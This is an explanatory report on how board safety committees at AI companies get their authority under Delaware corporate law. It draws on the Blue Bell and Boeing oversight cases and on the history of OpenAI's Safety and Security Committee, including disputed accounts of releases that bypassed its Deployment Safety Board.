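# Scope and authority of board safety committees at AI companies

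## What a board safety committee is and where its powers come from

A board safety committee is a group of company directors who oversee the safety of what the company makes. At an AI company, they mostly oversee how staff train and test models, how the company guards them against theft, and when customers can use them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, formed such a committee in May 2024, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also has one. The large listed technology companies mostly leave AI risk to board committees with broader responsibilities. Directors have a legal reason to set up something of the kind, because their duty of oversight requires them to try in good faith to set up and monitor a system for reporting central risks. But Delaware's corporate statute does not specify what powers a safety committee must have.

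A board safety committee's powers come from a few legal documents, many of them unpublished, and from the corporate law under which the board adopts them. As a result, one committee can stop a launch while another with the same name can only give written advice about it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware corporate law governs their committees.

### Who can bind the company

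The board of directors is a corporation's highest governing body and can give orders to its officers. A board committee is a smaller group of directors to which the board delegates some of its work or power. Within the limits of that delegation, a committee's decision has the same force as a decision by the board.

A management safety group consists of employees. OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI (2025) described as a cross-functional body that evaluates risk levels and mitigations and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Such a group can be very important day to day, and a chief executive may promise to follow its recommendations. But its authority comes from people higher in the company, who can withdraw it or overrule the group in a particular case.

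Outside advisers usually have less authority than a board committee. When OpenAI (2024) announced its board committee, it also said it would consult John Carlin and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity official. Even if a company organizes such advisers into a standing council, the council cannot bind the company unless a legal document gives it that power, and usually none does.

The same OpenAI announcement shows how easily the types of committee can be confused. Four directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, led the new committee, and five senior technical staff were also to be members. Delaware law requires a committee that exercises board power to consist of directors. The mixed membership did not conflict with that rule because the committee's task was to make recommendations to the full board, which non-directors can also do.

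### Section 141

Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law sets the rules for boards and their committees, mostly in four subsections.

Under subsection (a), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors" unless the statute or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The certificate, the founding document a company files with the state, can move a power from the board to somebody else, who then takes on the duties that go with it. Founders who wanted a safety body that directors could not overrule would start with the certificate.

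The certificate of incorporation can also limit what directors may consider. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left a nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI on the restructuring describes a provision in the for-profit's certificate that requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

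The second paragraph of subsection (c) governs committees at every corporation formed since July 1, 1996. It lets a board create a committee of one or more directors, which may exercise "all the powers and authority of the board", but only to the extent that a board resolution or the bylaws provide. A committee cannot adopt, amend or repeal bylaws. It also cannot approve or recommend matters (other than the election and removal of directors) that the statute sends to stockholders for a vote, such as most mergers.

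Neither limit applies to the release of an AI model. Delaware law allows a board to give its safety committee the final decision on launches, so if a committee lacks that power, it is probably because the board chose not to grant it.

Subsection (f) allows a board or committee to act without a meeting or any discussion if every member agrees in writing or electronically. Lawyers call this a unanimous written consent, and the company files it with its minutes. OpenAI's nonprofit board used one, dated September 15, 2024, to grant its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) the authority it has today.

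Subsection (j) extends these rules to nonprofits. A nonprofit of this type has no stock, so it has "members" instead of stockholders, who may simply be the people entitled to elect its board. Section 141 applies to it with "members" in place of "stockholders", except where its certificate provides otherwise. The certificate may set a quorum below one third of the governing body, or establish a different way of running the organisation. OpenAI's SSC belongs to the nonprofit, so anyone applying the default rules to it needs to check the nonprofit's certificate first.

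### Which document, and who can change it

How easily a safety committee's powers can be removed depends on which document grants them. The certificate of incorporation ranks highest among a company's governing documents. Amending it generally requires board action, a stockholder vote and a public filing, so it is the hardest of these documents to change and the easiest for outsiders to find.

Bylaws may contain anything about running the company that does not conflict with the law or the certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation* gives the power to change them to the stockholders, or to the voting members of a nonprofit. The certificate can also give the board this power, but doing so does not take it away from the stockholders or members.

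A board resolution ranks below both. A majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum can pass one, and a similar majority can repeal it a month later. A committee charter is the document that states a committee's purpose, duties, powers and membership. However long or formal it is, it usually takes effect only because the board adopts it by resolution, and the board can rewrite it the same way.

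A unanimous written consent is no harder to undo than an ordinary resolution, even though every director must sign it. The directors must be unanimous only because they are acting without a meeting. Once the consent takes effect, an ordinary majority at a later meeting can amend or revoke it, unless the certificate or bylaws require more.

Section 141(c) of Delaware's corporation law ranks a board resolution below a bylaw, and that ranking decided part of *Hollinger International v. Black* (2004) in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Conrad Black controlled a newspaper company, Hollinger International, through a holding company with 72.8% of the votes. He arranged to sell the holding company, breaking promises he had made to the newspaper company's board, and the board set up a committee to respond. The holding company then amended the newspaper company's bylaws to abolish the committee. The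 newspaper company argued that only directors could eliminate a committee that directors had created. The judge, Leo Strine, rejected that argument and held that stockholders can abolish a board's committee by bylaw.

Strine still struck the amendments down, because Black had used them to complete a string of breaches of contract and duty. This gives a safety committee only limited protection, since it takes a lawsuit to prove that a controlling owner's purpose was inequitable. The opinion also cites an earlier Delaware case, *Frantz*, which upheld bylaws requiring the full board to ratify every committee action unanimously. Owners who wanted to avoid the embarrassment of abolishing a safety committee could keep it but require every director to approve each of its decisions.

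A contract differs in that neither party can change it alone. OpenAI needed one because the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit, while the for-profit builds and releases the models, and a committee of one corporation has no built-in authority over another. The memorandum provides for a contract between the two corporations that gives the SSC the right to approve the for-profit's safety and security actions.

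Contracts of this kind raise the question of how far a company can promise away decisions that section 141(a) gives to its board. In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to enforce parts of an agreement between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder because they took too much authority from the board. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses and Vacates Moelis as Time-Barred* (2026), the legislature then addressed the ruling by statute, and in January 2026 the state's Supreme Court reversed it because the challenge had come too late. Contractual approval rights look safer than they did in early 2024, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether the agreement had gone too far.

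### One release, four clauses

Larch AI, an invented company, has nine directors, four of whom make up its safety committee. Management plans to release a new model on Friday. On Wednesday the committee learns from the test results that staff have not finished checking whether the model will help users write malware. All four members object, but whether that stops the release depends on the clause that defines the committee's powers.

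If the clause reads "The committee shall advise the board on the safety of major releases," the committee can send the board an objection but cannot stop a release itself. The release goes ahead unless the board or the chief executive stops it before the release date. The advice still carries some weight. Section 141(e) of the Delaware General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on a committee's report, and a board that ignored an objection could hardly claim to have relied on it.

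OpenAI's committee began as an advisory body, and some reformers would give safety committees little more power than that. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that state law should require AI startups to have a safety committee of three independent directors. Yet its main task would be to "review and recommend to the Board" a compliance framework, backed by periodic audits. They model it partly on the audit committee of a listed company, which has more power because, by their account, it approves the auditors' services in advance.

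If the clause is instead "The committee shall review the safety assessment of each major release before launch," management must bring the assessment to the committee and wait for the committee to read it. The review fulfills the requirement, so Larch can still release the model on Friday even if its committee strongly objects to the assessment.

A power to review can cause more delay than its wording suggests, because members can ask for more data before they finish. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that this had happened many times. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony, in which Kolter also mentioned two formal requests for delay. This evidence somewhat overstates the effect of a clause that grants only review, because OpenAI's management was answering questions from a committee that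 could also delay a release.

The clause "The committee may delay a release until its safety concerns are addressed" gives Larch's committee the first power of its own, a halt power. If the committee votes on Thursday to delay, the model is not released. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) used very similar words to give its committee, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release. Such clauses leave open who decides when a concern has been addressed and whether the full board can lift the delay. The committee can use the power only if it learns of the problem and passes a motion before the launch.

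The last version, "No major release may proceed without the committee's prior approval," gives the committee an approval right. The four objectors don't have to pass anything to block a release. If they vote no or adjourn without voting, then on Friday management still lacks the approval it needs.

So far the halt power and the approval right have led to the same result, because all four members objected in time. But a real committee may fail to act because the test results arrive on Thursday night, two members are on a plane, or the four split evenly. The model then goes out on Friday under the first three clauses (once any required review is over), but not under the fourth. The outcome when nobody acts matters most because it applies when the committee is late, divided or uninformed, which is when a safety failure is most likely to get past it.

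The default also changes how management behaves before the vote. When the committee has only a halt power, a manager who wants to launch benefits from telling it late and telling it little, but an approval right means the manager has to seek a meeting with the members and persuade them.

If a committee of part-time directors must approve releases, its failure to meet can delay a harmless update or an urgent security fix, and each lost week hurts a company in a fast-moving market. Drafters often compromise with a clause such as "approval shall be deemed given if the committee does not object within 48 hours." That clause reduces the approval right to a power to halt a release within two days. Exceptions for "minor" or "urgent" releases can also weaken the approval right, depending on who decides which releases qualify.

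### Counting the votes

Under section 141(c)(4), unless a company's documents provide otherwise, a quorum is a majority of the directors then serving on the committee, and a motion passes if a majority of the members present vote for it. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against.

A two-member committee needs both members for a quorum, and both must agree to approve or halt a release. A four-member committee needs three members for a quorum. If three attend, two votes carry a motion; if all four attend, it takes three. Action by written consent requires every member's agreement on a committee of any size.

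The number needed to pass a motion is the same whether the motion is to approve or to halt. What differs is how many objectors it takes to keep a model from going out:

| Committee | Votes to carry any motion | Objectors who can stop a release under an approval right | Objectors needed to stop it under a halt power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members, both present | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Four members, three present | 2 | 2 | 2 |
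| Four members, all present | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Two members, by written consent | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Four members, by written consent | 4 | 1 | 4 |

In the written-consent rows, a single refusal only prevents the committee from acting without a meeting. On a committee of four, the other three members can still call a meeting and outvote the objector.

Attendance can have odd effects when Larch's four-member committee is evenly split over a release that needs its approval. If all four attend, the vote ties and the release fails. If one objector is absent, the release passes two to one. If both objectors are absent, the committee lacks a quorum and cannot approve anything. So if only one objector can attend, that member can block the release by staying away too. If the committee instead has the power to halt a release, the two members who favour the release can prevent a halt by staying away.

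A company's certificate, bylaws or a board resolution may raise the committee's quorum, or lower it to no less than a third of the members. They may raise the share of votes needed to pass a motion, but not lower it below a majority of those present. A committee may also delegate its powers to a subcommittee, even one with a single director, unless its founding documents forbid it. This could let a chair halt or approve a launch alone.

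If Larch's committee gets its approval right from a board resolution, the board can repeal that resolution. Five of the nine directors make a quorum, and three votes out of five carry a motion. The five directors who do not sit on the committee could therefore give whatever notice the bylaws require, meet without the committee's members, and abolish the approval right by three votes to two.

### Six questions to ask of any committee

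An outsider can learn only part of what they need to know from clauses like Larch's. Six questions cover the rest, and OpenAI's published documents include wording relevant to each.

1. What does the committee cover? This is its scope. The memorandum quotes the SSC's written consent as covering safety and security processes "with respect to model development and deployment". "Development" plausibly takes in training. "Deployment" might or might not include internal deployment, where staff or the company's own systems use a model that the public never sees.

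2. What can it do? The verbs matter here: "advise", "review", "delay", "approve". Under the memorandum, the SSC can order the company to reduce a risk, and its strongest measure is "halting the release of models or AI systems". A power to halt a release does not by itself include a power to halt training.

3. What must it be told? Under OpenAI's 2024 update, company leadership briefs the committee, which leaves management to choose what goes into the briefing. The memorandum goes further and entitles the chair to "all information regularly shared with the PBC Board", plus anything else about AI safety and security that the for-profit's board receives. A problem that never reaches that board would still fall outside this entitlement.

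4. Who sits on it? In May 2024 the answer included the chief executive, whose own launches the committee was there to examine. The memorandum requires a chair who "will not be a director on the PBC Board", but it sets no such condition for the other members.

5. Who can change its powers? The first thing to look for is the type of document, then any promise made to an outsider. OpenAI's nonprofit owes the California Attorney General "advance notice" of material changes to the SSC's authority. Notice gives the state time to object. It does not give the state a veto.

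6. What can outsiders see? Disclosure rules reach some of these documents and miss others. OpenAI must give the Attorney General the contract behind the SSC's approval right, but the memorandum does not require it to publish the text. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain was still asking for the release of both the contract wording and the 2024 written consent, on the ground that without them nobody outside could tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

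## Blue Bell and Boeing: what board records showed about safety oversight

The Delaware cases involving Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, and Boeing are the leading examples of a court judging a board's safety oversight from the board's own records. In both cases, people had died, shareholders obtained the board minutes before they sued, and the minutes contained very little about safety. Neither company had a board safety committee at the time. Boeing later created one, so its case also gives some evidence of what such a committee adds.

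### The duty of oversight

Directors' duty of oversight comes from a 1996 Delaware Court of Chancery decision by Judge William Allen about Caremark International, a health-care company accused of making illegal payments to doctors. Ten years later, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Stone v. Ritter*. Directors breach the duty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

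Shareholders rarely win these cases. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law", partly because a shareholder has to prove bad faith, and a disaster alone does not prove it. The claim also belongs to the company, so a shareholder who wants to pursue it on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) must first give the judge reason to doubt that the board could decide impartially whether to sue. The shareholder must support both points with specific facts at the start of the case, before the other side has to hand over any documents.

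### Blue Bell's minutes

Blue Bell Creameries makes little besides ice cream. In early 2015 listeria, a potentially deadly bacterium, spread from its plants into its products. Eight adults in Kansas and Texas fell ill, and three died. The company recalled all its products, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it accepted an investment on terms that hurt its existing shareholders, one of whom sued.

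The case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, reached Delaware's Supreme Court, where Leo Strine, the judge in *Hollinger*, had become chief justice. Strine (2019) compared what Blue Bell's managers knew with what its board minutes recorded. No trial had taken place, so he had to draw every fair inference in the shareholder's favor.

| Date | What managers knew | What the board minutes contain |
|---|---|---|
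| January 2014 | An outside laboratory twice reported listeria at the Oklahoma plant | Nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and coliform bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations and "a good report" from an environmental regulator |
| September 2014 | Repeated positive tests, ten over the whole year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
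| February 19, 2015 | Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria |

Blue Bell's board first discussed the problem two days after the first recall, then left the response to management. A month later, as the recall grew, it passed a resolution supporting the chief executive.

The trial judge had dismissed the case because he thought the shareholder was complaining that a monitoring system had worked badly, not that there wasn't one. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside audits and government inspections, and its executives regularly briefed the board on operations. The Supreme Court reversed because managers handled the manual, audits and inspections, and nothing required them to pass the results to the directors. Strine added that managers probably mention some operational matter at every board meeting of every company, so the duty would mean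 nothing if such briefings were enough to satisfy it.

Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time for the subject, and did not require managers to report on it. Strine did not require any one of these measures, because directors have wide discretion over how they monitor a company. But Blue Bell had no system of any kind for monitoring a risk he called "mission critical". The board had heard about the good audit but not the bad laboratory results, which is predictable when managers choose what directors hear.

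The ruling also addressed which directors count as independent. The trial judge thought W.J. Rankin, a director, could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive, because Rankin had retired from Blue Bell and had once voted against him on a governance question. The Supreme Court disagreed. Rankin had spent 28 years at the company and owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. Strine reasoned that voting against a colleague is a much smaller step than suing him.

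Blue Bell was a private company, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court's Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points out. An AI developer therefore cannot avoid the oversight duty by staying private.

### Boeing's audit committee

Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in all.

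In September 2021, Court of Chancery judge Morgan Zurn let the main claim against Boeing's directors go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. No Boeing board committee had the specific job of overseeing airplane safety. The audit committee was responsible for overseeing risk, which made Boeing look better defended than Blue Bell. It evaluated the company's general approach to risk and took the lead on financial, disclosure and compliance risks, but its yearly reviews of compliance risk did not address airplane safety.

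The full board's minutes also showed that safety was not a regular agenda item. Managers reported on it when they saw fit, mostly with favorable news. The directors waited more than three weeks after the Lion Air crash to hold a call about it, and attendance was optional. Zurn treated the crash as a red flag the board had ignored, so the claim survived on both grounds in *Stone*. She also took public statements that overstated what the board had done as a sign that directors knew what they should have been doing.

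This reasoning matters for any company that leaves AI risk to its audit committee. A remit broad enough to cover AI risk will not protect directors much if the agendas and minutes show that they never discussed it.

Boeing's directors settled before trial for $237.5 million. Their insurers paid the money to Boeing because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf. According to Carrier Management (2021), the shareholders' lawyers could take up to $29.7 million of it, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal* (Montgomery, 2022) puts the cost of the crashes to Boeing at about $22.5 billion, nearly a hundred times the settlement.

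The settlement also required Boeing to keep the roles of chair and chief executive separate and to publish annual safety reports. It gave employees who do certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) an ombudsperson for at least five years. FOX 13 Seattle's *Judge approves $237.5M Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max* reports that the terms also included a new director with aviation or safety experience. The Blue Bell case also ended in a settlement, so neither case produced a finding after trial that the directors had breached their duty.

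### The committee Boeing created

Boeing already had an Aerospace Safety Committee by the time of Zurn's ruling. The board set it up in August 2019, five months after the second crash, and Boeing (2019) announced it as a permanent committee the next month. Boeing's *10 Fundamental Changes* states publicly that the committee "oversees and ensures" the safe design, manufacture and maintenance of the company's products.

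Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) gives the committee a smaller role, which is to assist the board in overseeing safety, from design and certification through production and maintenance. The committee reviews areas such as the quality management system and product development programs, and it may make recommendations to the board. It has no power to approve a new aircraft or halt a production line. Under the same terms, Larch AI's committee could not stop the company from releasing its model on Friday.

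The charter is much stronger on keeping the committee informed. Boeing's chief engineer and chief aerospace safety officer must ensure that every committee meeting covers significant safety events since the last one, in enough detail for members to understand management's judgment. At least twice a year, the committee reviews the FAA's airworthiness directives (mandatory safety orders) for Boeing planes and any significant correspondence with the agency. Safety, quality and manufacturing executives can speak to the committee in closed session, and it can hire outside experts at Boeing's expense. These terms provide most of what Strine found missing at Blue Bell.

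The committee has at least three directors, all independent and, "to the extent possible", with relevant expertise. The board elects them every year, can remove any member at any time, and decides on changes to the charter. Motions at meetings need at least two votes, so the chair cannot pass one alone. The committee also advises on the safety part of executives' performance reviews, and managers may take this advice more seriously than a recommendation about process.

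On January 5, 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 a few minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, found that workers had opened the plug at Boeing's factory for a nearby repair and closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing could find no record of the work.

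By then, the committee had existed for more than four years. Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2021) included manufacture and production in the committee's purpose, so the failure fell within its scope. The accident is good evidence against the claim that such a committee "ensures" safety, since a company can have a safety committee of independent directors, with a wide scope and a right to regular reports, and still deliver a plane with missing bolts.

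It is weaker evidence that the committee did its job badly, because directors do not inspect bolts themselves. Boeing does not publish the committee's minutes, so outsiders cannot tell what managers had told it about factory quality, what it recommended, or whether anyone acted on its advice. Even the power to order a halt would not have helped members who had not heard about the problem. There is also no way to count the accidents the committee may have prevented.

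Boeing did not change the committee's basic role after the accident. The *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2024), dated ten months later, still describes the committee as "assisting the Board". The committee met 12 times that year, according to Fintool's *David Joyce*, a profile of one Boeing director, and its chair joined the company's meetings with shareholders about the accident. Twelve meetings is a lot for a board committee and shows effort, but outsiders can't tell from the number how much influence the committee had.

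### How shareholders get the papers

Shareholders in both cases got their evidence through section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a shareholder inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The shareholder must send a written demand under oath, and can ask the Court of Chancery to order an inspection if the company refuses or does not reply within five business days. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) cites the Boeing settlement as proof of how much these demands matter, since they supply the specific facts that a *Caremark* claim needs.

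Until 2025 the statute did not define "books and records", and Boeing's shareholders could quote emails as well as minutes. Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, replaced that open wording with a list. The list, reproduced by Counsel Stack, includes the certificate of incorporation, the bylaws, the minutes of board and committee meetings, records of their actions, and the materials directors received "in connection with actions taken". It leaves out emails and texts among directors, officers and managers (Mayer Brown, 2025). According to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025), the new rules apply to demands made after February 17, 2025, and let a company black out passages unrelated to the stockholder's purpose.

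A stockholder can obtain records outside the list in two ways. If a company has no minutes or records of a committee's actions, the court may order it to produce their "functional equivalent". For any other document, the stockholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is necessary. Kennedys' *Books and records disputes in Delaware will look a little different now* treats as an open question how a stockholder could show such a need.

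Supporters of the amendment argue that it mostly writes existing case law into the statute and clarifies the procedure. Critics, including pension fund advocates, warn that it will weaken shareholders' oversight of directors and executives, as Mondaq's *The Basics on Books and Records and SB 21* reports. The critics seem right about safety cases, where the important question is often what managers knew and did not pass on. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld other parts of the act in February 2026, but Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) does not list the change to section 220 among them.

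Members of an AI company's safety committee take a risk if they work mostly through calls and messages and keep very short minutes. A judge may infer, as Strine did, that nobody discussed a subject the minutes don't mention. After the Boeing ruling, the law firm Weil Gotshal stressed that boards should document their safety oversight in a form they can hand over under section 220 (*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021).

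But short minutes can also protect a company. Blue Bell's shareholder could show that managers knew about the listeria because government inspectors and an outside laboratory had put their findings in writing. AI companies have fewer outside inspectors, so proof that managers knew of an alarming test result would probably be in emails and chat messages, which are now much harder for shareholders to get. The rule on functional equivalents helps if the committee kept no minutes, but it may not help if the minutes are only two lines long.

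The list covers materials tied to "actions taken", so a company whose committee only reviews things could argue that listening to a briefing is not an action. If courts accept that argument, slides used to warn the committee about a model could stay private because the committee took no action on them.

Only stockholders can use section 220 in this way, which excludes customers, the public and employees without shares. A stockholder can sometimes inspect a subsidiary's records, but OpenAI's SSC belongs to the nonprofit that controls the for-profit. An investor in OpenAI Group PBC could ask for papers that went to the for-profit's board, but has no right under section 220 to minutes that only the nonprofit holds.

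### Good faith, and risks that no law forbids

Even complete records would show only whether the directors tried to oversee safety. Strine wrote that the court was not examining how effective Blue Bell's oversight had been, and he listed earlier cases that failed because they challenged only the effectiveness of oversight. One involved a bank that had paid $50 million in fines for breaching the Bank Secrecy Act. Another involved General Motors, whose customers had died. The company had a system for reporting risk to the board, and in the judge's view the shareholders were arguing only that it should have had a better one.

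The same rule would protect an AI company's directors if they read every test result and approved a release in good faith, even if they turned out to be terribly wrong. It also rewards a committee for holding regularly scheduled meetings and keeping good minutes, whatever the quality of its decisions.

Lawyers disagree about whether the duty covers AI risk when the company breaks no specific law. On the narrow view, *Caremark* concerns only compliance with the law. *Marchand* refers to a company's "central compliance risks", and both Blue Bell and Boeing were subject to detailed safety regulation. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to subprime mortgages, because it did not want to make directors liable for misjudging business risk.

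In 2022, the same court dismissed a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The board committee responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board on the subject for about two years. Judge Sam Glasscock still found no bad faith and stressed that the directors had not let the company break any law. By that reasoning, releasing a dangerous but legal AI model looks like a business decision, which judges are badly placed to second-guess.

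The broader view starts from Strine's point that food safety was critical at Blue Bell because the company could thrive only if customers trusted its ice cream. He gave the directors no credit for the company's nominal compliance with FDA rules, and he described the duty as covering a company's operational viability and financial performance as well as its legal compliance. An AI developer whose business would collapse if its model helped someone build a weapon is in a similar position, whether or not a statute covers that exact failure. The duty also requires very little, since a judge can check whether directors made an honest attempt at oversight without deciding whether a release was wise.

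The decided cases support the narrow view, because the claims that survived mostly involved a breach of some law or regulation. That view will protect AI companies less as legislatures pass AI safety laws. Once a statute requires a developer to test its models or follow its own safety rules, a board that never asks whether staff are doing so will closely resemble Blue Bell's.

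## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as set up in 2024

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 as an advisory group that included the chief executive. That September, the board turned it into a committee of four outside directors with some authority to delay a model's release. The extent of that authority is hard to tell because OpenAI described it ambiguously and outsiders know little more than one phrase of the document that grants it.

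### The "second key"

Before OpenAI existed, its founders discussed a check on dangerous releases that was stronger on paper than the one the company announced in 2024. In June 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk about starting an AI lab with a five-person governance board. He wrote that the person running the team "probably shouldn't be on the governance board", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In October, Altman proposed a Safety Board, with himself and Musk as its first two members and perhaps three more within a year. He called it the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* summarises both exchanges, which were exhibits when Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI went to trial in April 2026.

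Altman proposed a legal structure for the idea in an email on November 20, 2015, which OpenAI (2024) published. The lab would be a Delaware nonprofit. Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would sit on its board, along with two outsiders elected by majority vote. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule.

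This rule gives the directors an approval right. If they did nothing, the technology would not be released, and a researcher who released it anyway might be breaking a contract. Bylaws are also a somewhat safer place for such a rule than a board resolution. The rule's weakness is that it applies only once somebody decides that a technology might endanger humanity, and a lab's leaders are unlikely to think that about a product they are keen to launch.

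Musk replied the same day about pay, corporate structure and the lab's independence from Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman then ran, but did not mention the release rule. It is unclear whether the founders ever adopted it. Field's summary of the certificate of incorporation from that December covers OpenAI's charitable purpose and does not mention the rule. But Altman had planned to put it in the bylaws, which Delaware corporations do not file with the state.

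### The Deployment Safety Board

By the time OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, it had a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, its main investor, that reviewed models before release. Despite the name, it was not a committee of OpenAI's directors. The directors could fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but they relied on him and his staff to tell them what the safety board had reviewed and decided. Several people who worked at OpenAI or sat on its board have since described releases that bypassed the safety board, or said that Altman misdescribed its decisions.

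In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that the board had approved only one. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* includes a similar account by the journalist Ronan Farrow, who was writing about a New Yorker investigation of Altman. In it, Toner asked for documentation and found no approval for the most controversial features. The two reports probably describe the same event and may both come from Toner, so the second adds little support to the first.

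The evidence is better for a test in India, where Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified at the trial that the model itself did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that she took the launch as a sign that OpenAI was not upholding its safety processes. Microsoft at first denied that the test had happened this way and then reversed itself, according to a letter to Altman from Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress.

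Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a different model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

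Two former directors also complained that Altman had not kept the board informed. Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, who was also on the board, said that all the directors had voiced "extreme concern" about getting no notice (for both accounts, see Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Toner had already said in a May 2024 interview that Altman withheld information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at the company (Fortune, 2024).

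Altman said that same week that he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection. OpenAI had given its main reply in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the board's firing of Altman in November 2023 and his return within days. OpenAI said WilmerHale found that the firing came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security. Zilis objected at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

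Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Altman answered general questions about his trustworthiness on the stand. He does not seem to have replied publicly to the specific claims about the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI. That is a fair point against Musk, but it doesn't address what she said about India.

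Most of these witnesses had reasons to be hard on Altman. Toner had voted to fire him, Zilis has children with Musk, and Murati now runs a competing company. But Murati's testimony is hard to dismiss as a grudge, because she also said that she had wanted Altman back after the firing and that the board's process could not be trusted. No court has decided whose version is right. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, DW reported.

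If the accounts are accurate, formal power does little for directors who cannot trust what they are told. OpenAI's board could remove the chief executive, which no safety committee can do, and it eventually did. Yet by these accounts, Toner discovered the problem with the GPT-4 enhancements only because she did not rely on what Altman had told the board. A committee with the power to delay releases would have had the same difficulty unless it also had a right to see the safety board's records.

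### From recommendations to a power to delay

OpenAI announced the first version of the SSC on May 28, 2024, at a bad time for its reputation on safety. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control far more capable AI, had resigned that month, complaining that management had not given his team the promised resources. OpenAI then disbanded the team. According to Fortune, Leike joined Anthropic the day OpenAI announced the committee.

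Bret Taylor chaired both OpenAI's board and the committee. The other directors on it were Altman, Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined them in June. The committee had a wide scope, covering critical safety and security decisions for OpenAI's "projects and operations", but it could only make recommendations. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and developing the company's processes and safeguards. The full board would then review its proposals, and OpenAI would publish an update on the ones it adopted.

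Altman sat on the committee that examined OpenAI's safeguards and on the board that received its advice, and he led the managers who would carry out the board's decisions. There was a practical reason to include him and the five senior technical staff, who knew more about the models than the outside directors did. But the committee could have questioned them without making them members, and in 2015 Altman himself thought that whoever ran the lab should not sit on its governance board.

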